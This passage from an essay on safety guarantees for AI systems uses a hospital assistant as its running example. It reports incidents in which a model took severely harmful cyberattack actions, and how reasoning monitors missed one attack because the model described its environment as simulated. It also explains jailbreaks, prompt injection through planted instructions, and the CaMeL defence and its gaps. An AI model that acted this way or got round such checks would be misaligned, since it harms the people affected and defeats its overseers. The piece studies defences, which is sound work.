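These incidents also show that a low average rate of harmful behaviour can hide a high rate in a particular situation. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious as these four incidents, which involved seven runs in total, or about one in 69 million. But in a reconstruction of the situation, with a task that had no solution within its permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos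 5.1 did so roughly 30 percent of the time. Both kinds of rate can be true because hardly any of the 481 million transcripts would have contained that situation, which Anthropic had never tested before release.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. The models in the incidents also ran without the filters used on the public versions. The filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth.

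### How institutions live with human error

Hospital staff also misremember doses and fall for lies, yet hospitals rely on them. Russinovich and colleagues note that jailbreaks that escalate gradually, with each request building on the last, reliably work on humans too. Hospitals do not require a worst-case guarantee from nurses, and they get acceptable safety from fallible staff by licensing them, locking the drug cabinet, requiring a second signature for dangerous drugs and keeping records.

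It is unreasonable to demand perfection from a model, but some safeguards against human error and deception work less well for software. A hospital's nurses have different gaps in their knowledge, so a second nurse will often notice what the first one missed. Copies of one model tend to share their consistent errors, so a second copy will often approve the mistake. A con artist who fails to fool a nurse risks being reported to the police, but an attacker can practise on a model in private. An attack that works at one hospital may also work at every other hospital that uses the same assistant.

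Human reviewers bring back some of that variety. But Russinovich and colleagues write that reviewers get tired, miss subtle errors and trust machines too much. They cite a study in which people followed a robot's instructions in an emergency even though they had just seen it perform badly. If the assistant makes one error in 1,000 answers and a pharmacist catches 90 percent of them, an error reaches a patient once in every 10,000 answers. If months of good answers make the pharmacist careless and the catch rate drops to 50 percent, an error gets through once in every 2,000.

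A bounded risk may also be enough. Regulators rightly approve medicines that have serious side effects in a known fraction of patients when the benefits are larger. But nobody searches for the patients in whom a drug will fail, while attackers do search for inputs that make a language model fail. An average failure rate gives a useful limit on total harm if the inputs stay roughly as they were in testing and no single failure can do very much damage. A hospital that puts its assistant on a public website has little control over the inputs, but it has much more control over how much damage a failure can do.

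### Guarantees for the system around the model

The simplest way to limit damage is to limit permissions, for example by letting the assistant send data only to the patient's own screen. But useful permissions are often open to abuse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a model that is allowed to send email, where a planted instruction can still leak private data in a plausible-looking message.

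CaMeL is a more selective approach, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It separates the text that decides what happens from the text that only supplies information. Suppose a patient asks the medical assistant to email their latest test results to their family doctor, whose address is in an uploaded letter. CaMeL handles the request in stages:

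1. A planning model reads the patient's request, but not the letter, and writes a short program. The program finds the results, gets the address and sends the email.
2. A second model reads the letter and extracts the address. It has no access to tools, so it can't send anything itself.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each value with where the value came from and who may see it.
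4. Before each action, the interpreter checks these labels against the hospital's policies.

A hidden command in the letter can't add a step, because the planning model wrote the program without reading the letter. But it could still make the second model return an attacker's address. The labels guard against this. If hospital policy allows test results to go only to addresses in its own directory, the interpreter blocks the email.

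On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as handling email, banking and booking travel, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. Losing seven percentage points seems reasonable in exchange for a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognising attacks, although a hospital would also need people to write and maintain the policies.

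CaMeL's guarantee covers what the system does with data and tools, not whether its output is true. If a patient only wants a summary of a web page about statins, text on the page can make the summary false without causing any forbidden action. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it does not protect against jailbreaks. If the planning model misinterprets the patient's request and writes the wrong program, the interpreter will run it as long as it breaks no policy.

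The protection of data also has gaps. An attacker may be able to infer a private value from the system's visible behaviour, such as how many times it contacts an outside website. CaMeL's programs are written in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that features inherited from Python make programs hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. It recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and limited loops. When a policy requires the user's approval, protection also depends on users reading what they approve, which they may stop doing after many requests.

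### Outputs that a program can check

Some outputs, most clearly mathematical proofs, can be verified regardless of what went wrong inside the model. In a language such as Lean, a proof is code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules. If a model invents a theorem or skips a case, the kernel rejects the proof. Readers therefore need to trust only the kernel and the statement it checked, not the model.

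A reliable checker also lets honest users benefit from repeated attempts, as attackers do, because only one attempt has to succeed. A model that finds a valid proof in only 1 of 100 independent attempts has a 99.3 percent chance of finding at least one in 500. The 495 or so failed attempts use computing time, but the checker rejects them all.

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. If someone leaves out a condition when translating a problem into Lean, the model may prove a true statement that isn't the intended one. For most mathematics, experts can find such mistakes by reading the statement, because the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

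Checks are less reliable when they depend on the model's own account of its actions. Anthropic ran new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, on the records of the cybersecurity incidents. The monitors missed the attack by Mythos 5 because they relied on its reasoning, which described the environment as simulated. A check on the action itself, such as whether the model is uploading a package to a public repository, doesn't depend on the model's claim about its environment.

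The hospital could apply the same principle to doses. An ordinary program could compare every dose in the assistant's answers with the maximum for the patient's age and weight, and block any that are too high. If the program reads the answer correctly and its table of maximum doses is right, it will block an excessive dose whether the cause was a hallucination, a jailbreak or a planted instruction. It can't determine whether the patient should be taking the drug at all, which depends on symptoms, history and a diagnosis that may be wrong.
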